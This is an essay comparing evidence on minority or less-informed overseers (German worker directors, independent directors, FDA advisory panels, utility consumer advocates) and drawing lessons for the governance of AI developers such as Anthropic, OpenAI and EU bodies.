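From 1952, German law gave workers' representatives at least a third of the seats on the supervisory board of nearly every stock corporation. This board hires, monitors and dismisses the executives, and takes part in major decisions such as large investments. In 1994 the government wanted to abolish the rule for corporations with up to 500 employees, but the opposition, which controlled the upper house of parliament, wanted to keep it. Under their compromise, corporations registered before 10 August 1994 had to keep their worker directors, while newer ones with up to 500 employees could not have any.

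*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after it. The politicians had reached their compromise only in late May, so founders had little time to delay registering, and the researchers found no sign that they did. The researchers used limited liability companies, whose rules stayed the same, to check whether younger companies differed for some other reason.

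Worker directors raised pay by an estimated 0.4% to 2.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers could rule out an effect above about 4%. By comparison, American union members typically earn 10% to 20% more than comparable workers, according to Jäger and Schoefer (2026) in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*.

Opponents of worker directors also made inaccurate predictions. Jäger and colleagues found that corporations with worker directors had 40% to 50% more long-term capital, whereas in 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had expected workers to use up a company's assets and investors to stay away.

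Aghion and Tirole's model suggests why the seats might affect investment but not pay. A minority can get its way on matters that the majority cares little about, and shareholders care a lot about wages. They may mind a new factory less, and executives often like running a bigger company. It is unclear whether the extra capital is good, because workers may take a longer view than shareholders, or they may be helping managers expand the company for the managers' own benefit.

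Worker directors on German boards should have more real authority than their votes suggest, because most decisions are unanimous, they have full rights to information, and many also sit on the works council, which deals with the employer directly. But if these advantages had much effect on pay, the comparison should have shown it. Jäger and Schoefer add that many European workplaces already consult workers informally, and that strong unions and labour laws may leave worker directors with little to add. That explanation looks weaker for France, where labour relations are much more hostile, yet a study of worker directors introduced in 2015 found similar results.

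The German result is relevant to overseers who hold a minority of seats and want something the majority opposes. Anthropic's board comes close to this situation, because the directors whom its trust elects by itself are a minority and, like German worker directors, must also weigh the company's interests. They are likely to win arguments when the founders would give up little by agreeing, and to lose an argument over a launch that both sides care about unless the seventh director joins them. Unlike the German directors, they have no experience of working in the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without outvoting anybody, so the German result has little bearing on it.

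### Outside directors who know too little

After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American listed companies to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors. The stock exchanges then required a majority of independent directors on the whole board. Many companies already complied, but the others had to bring in outsiders.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used this difference to study how outside directors affect company performance. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where this was hard.

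In a 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues measured the cost of information about a company by counting the financial analysts who published forecasts of its earnings, and by measuring how far those forecasts differed from one another and from the actual earnings. A supermarket chain whose profits thirty analysts predict almost exactly would count as easy to understand, while a company with only two analysts, who disagree and are both wrong, would count as hard.

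In the draft, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of outside directors was associated with a return on assets about 2.9 points higher over five years in the companies that were easiest to understand, and about 3.9 points lower in the hardest. The two effects cancelled out on average, which may be why earlier researchers struggled to find any effect of outside directors. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size, because some of the draft's other estimates are hard to believe, such as a 387% increase in stock returns over the period when the companies that were easiest to understand switched from an insider to an outsider majority.

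Outsiders might also change how much a company discloses. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2013) examines this using a regulatory change that added independent directors. If outsiders do increase disclosure, a board of newcomers could start out knowing little but learn faster than the cost measures suggest, because it can demand better reports.

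For AI overseers, the condition is that outsiders can easily learn what insiders know. This is increasingly true of Anthropic's finances, now that the company has public shareholders, but not of safety, where no quarterly results show whether managers were right.

Duchin and colleagues also distinguish facts that only insiders know from facts that nobody knows. Better reporting helps only with the first kind. The Hugging Face breach was at first the second kind, because OpenAI's staff did not know about it.

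The researchers measured success by profits and share prices. A director who delayed a lucrative but dangerous model would count as a failure, although the public may want an AI overseer to do that. So the study is a reason to worry about ignorant directors, but it is poor evidence that such directors make a developer less safe.

### Drug advisers with ties to the maker

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, then makes its own decision. Many of these experts have worked for drug companies. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 panel members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The table compares members with different ties to the sponsor, the company that makes the drug under review. Its last column converts the odds into chances,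 assuming a member with no ties would be equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to no ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (could easily be chance) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| A seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Two earlier studies, one commissioned by the FDA, had found no significant link between ties and votes, according to Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). Pham-Kanter analyzed far more votes, so a real effect was easier to detect. But a company has a strong incentive to hire experts who already like its drug and would have voted for it anyway. The gap between 1.16 and 1.49 is also small enough that chance may account for some of it.

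Even a real bias may seldom change a panel's verdict. On a panel of 15 where everyone votes independently and is equally likely to go either way, the sponsor wins a majority half the time. If two members have ties only to the sponsor, and each votes for it 60% of the time, the sponsor wins about 54% of the time. If those two also sit on its advisory board, it wins about 64% of the time. The calculation leaves out members who persuade others in the discussion. The small effect of a few biased votes may partly explain the conflicting reports about the FDA's panels. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes research arguing that conflicts have little practical effect on outcomes.

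The FDA has since become stricter in some areas. Declared conflicts became rare on its cancer drug panel after 2007, but Hayes's *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* cites an analysis in which 27% of 385 meetings still had a voting member with a past financial tie.

The result about multiple ties is the least likely to carry over to AI. A drug company often gains when the FDA turns down a competitor's drug, so an adviser paid by both has reasons to lean each way. AI developers also compete, and one might welcome a delay to another's model. But they share an interest in weak testing rules, so grants from three developers would all give an expert reason to oppose a strict rule.

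An expert who has advised only one developer is a closer match, and AI has many panels that could create such ties. Someone who sat on OpenAI's Expert Council and later judged an OpenAI product for a government would be in the same position as the advisers in the table's last row. The EU bans Scientific Panel members from working for developers, but the ban does not remove the influence of earlier jobs.

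### Paid opponents in electricity hearings

Most American electricity customers have had no choice of supplier, so state commissions decide how much profit electricity companies may earn. Since the 1970s, 33 states have set up public offices to argue for consumers before these commissions. The offices have no vote. They do have money and rights:

- In 2009 a typical office had a budget of $1 million to $2 million and 10 to 15 staff.
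- It receives every filing and piece of evidence that a company gives the commission.
- It can bring its own witnesses and challenge the commission's decision in court.
- The commission must base its decision on the evidence and justify preferring one position to another, or a judge may overturn it.

In Illinois in 2006, Commonwealth Edison asked the state utility commission for a return of 11% on its shareholders' investment. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission allowed 10.045%.

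Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, examined 1,349 rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. Commissions in states with a consumer office allowed returns about 0.45 percentage points lower, against an average of 13.5%. For the average company in 2007, this came to $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income, and it saved a household about $6 a year. Companies in these states also asked for fewer reviews, probably because they expected worse results. In any given year, a company was 14 percentage points less likely to face a review if its state had an office. If the researchers had not accounted for the reviews that companies avoided, they would have estimated the office's effect on returns at only 0.33 points.

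The estimate depends on the 17 or so states that created an office during the period, because the researchers compared each state with itself over time. Most of these states did so in the early 1980s, when allowed returns were near their peak. The researchers adjusted for interest rates, but if that adjustment was imperfect, the estimated effect includes part of a fall in returns that happened everywhere. A check that used the presence of a state ombudsman to predict which states would have an office gave a larger effect, 0.83 points.

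Businesses may have paid for much of what households gained. Residential prices fell relative to business prices, which was worth about $42 a year to a household, compared with $6 from lower profits. The $42 figure depends on only three states that set up offices after 1990, so it could easily be wrong. But it is plausible that a paid advocate would favor households, because politicians whom households elect usually appoint the head of the office.

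This result applies only where the company must hand over its evidence at a hearing and officials must answer the other side's arguments. American AI rulemaking meets half of this condition, since agencies must consider comments, but commenters have no right to a developer's test results. A model release in the United States or the EU involves no such hearing, so a consumer office for AI would have no filings to read and nowhere to appeal. Its subject would also be harder, because it is difficult to reduce the risk of a release by a precise amount, the way a commission can cut a return from 11% to 10.045%.

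### Closing the gap in AI

Four ways of helping AI overseers learn more have some resemblance to the changes in these older fields.

| Measure | What AI overseers have now | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of their own | OpenAI's foundation can borrow the company's staff | Consumer offices did lower returns; larger commission staffs showed no clear effect |
| Rights to information | Strong on paper for OpenAI's foundation, weaker for Anthropic's trustees and the EU's panel | Board representation in Finland |
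| Money for civil society | EU grants to four groups that follow standards of every kind | Consumer offices |
| Outside evaluators with deep access | Required by the EU's code, with exemptions | Individual cases only |

#### Staff

Fremeth and colleagues also counted the employees of each state commission, relative to population, and found no clear link between a bigger staff and lower returns. Staff numbers are a crude measure, since commissions usually regulate other industries as well. Still, the contrast with consumer offices suggests that who the staff work for matters more than how many there are. A commission's employees have to weigh every side, while a consumer office's employees look for flaws in the company's case.

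OpenAI's committee could copy this cheaply. A few engineers who answer only to the committee, rather than staff on loan from the company, could prepare the strongest case against each launch.

Governments can also bring in outside experts temporarily. Von Knebel describes a Canadian programme that aims to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other sectors into the public service. Such exchanges teach officials things they can't learn from documents, though the experts take their knowledge with them when they leave. The evidence on whether exchanges also make regulators more sympathetic to industry is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which rewards competence. Others find that commissioners who later join the industry become friendlier to it in their last year in office.

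#### Information

Finland is the closest case to a test of giving workers information without votes. A 1991 reform gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation but let each company and its workers negotiate the form. Most arrangements amounted to sharing information and softer kinds of consultation. Jäger and Schoefer report small gains in pay, larger gains in productivity, and little change in workers' bargaining power over wages.

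That is encouraging for advisory bodies whose aims overlap with the developer's, such as a panel that helps managers spot faults before customers do, but less so for a body that may have to stop something profitable. Finnish companies may also have shared more because workers could not outvote them, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. The electricity results can't show the effect of the right to see filings alone, because every consumer office got staff and a right of appeal at the same time.

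Overseers can also have a right to be given reasons for decisions. Peru's communications and energy regulators publish their final decisions with a table that lists the comments they received and explains why they accepted or dismissed them. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice did something similar for their second draft, though nobody could overturn their reasons in court.

#### Money for civil society

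The Canada Energy Regulator offers a precedent for publicly funding participants, as it pays non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence and attend hearings. The consumer offices are the best evidence that such funding can change decisions, but a grant to attend a meeting provides much less support than a permanent office with its own experts.

Companies may fund the public's representatives if the public does not. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 FDA panel meetings from 2013 to 2022, most of which had one member speaking for patients and one for consumers. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these members was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the maker of the drug under review. Members often did not disclose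 these links at the meeting, and only about 2% of the FDA's disclosure form covers them.

Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these representatives voted differently, and a patient group can take a company's money and still criticise its drug. But reserving a seat for the public does not guarantee a member independent of the industry. Bodies that want civil-society members on AI panels should ask who funds the members' organisations as well as who employs the members.

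#### Evaluators with access

Nobody has compared developers that admit outside evaluators with similar ones that do not, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The most informative is probably METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, in which access to unpublished examples changed a qualified outsider's view. It is unknown whether the review changed anything Anthropic did, and METR could not have blocked a release.

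Who pays the evaluator also matters. Von Knebel notes that drug companies' fees fund much of the FDA's reviewing, and that this dependence has been accompanied by faster approvals and more withdrawals for safety reasons. An evaluator that gets its income from one developer resembles the drug adviser with a single sponsor. An evaluator with several clients could more easily risk losing one, but each client would still want a lenient report on its own model, so their interests would not cancel out as those of competing drug companies might.
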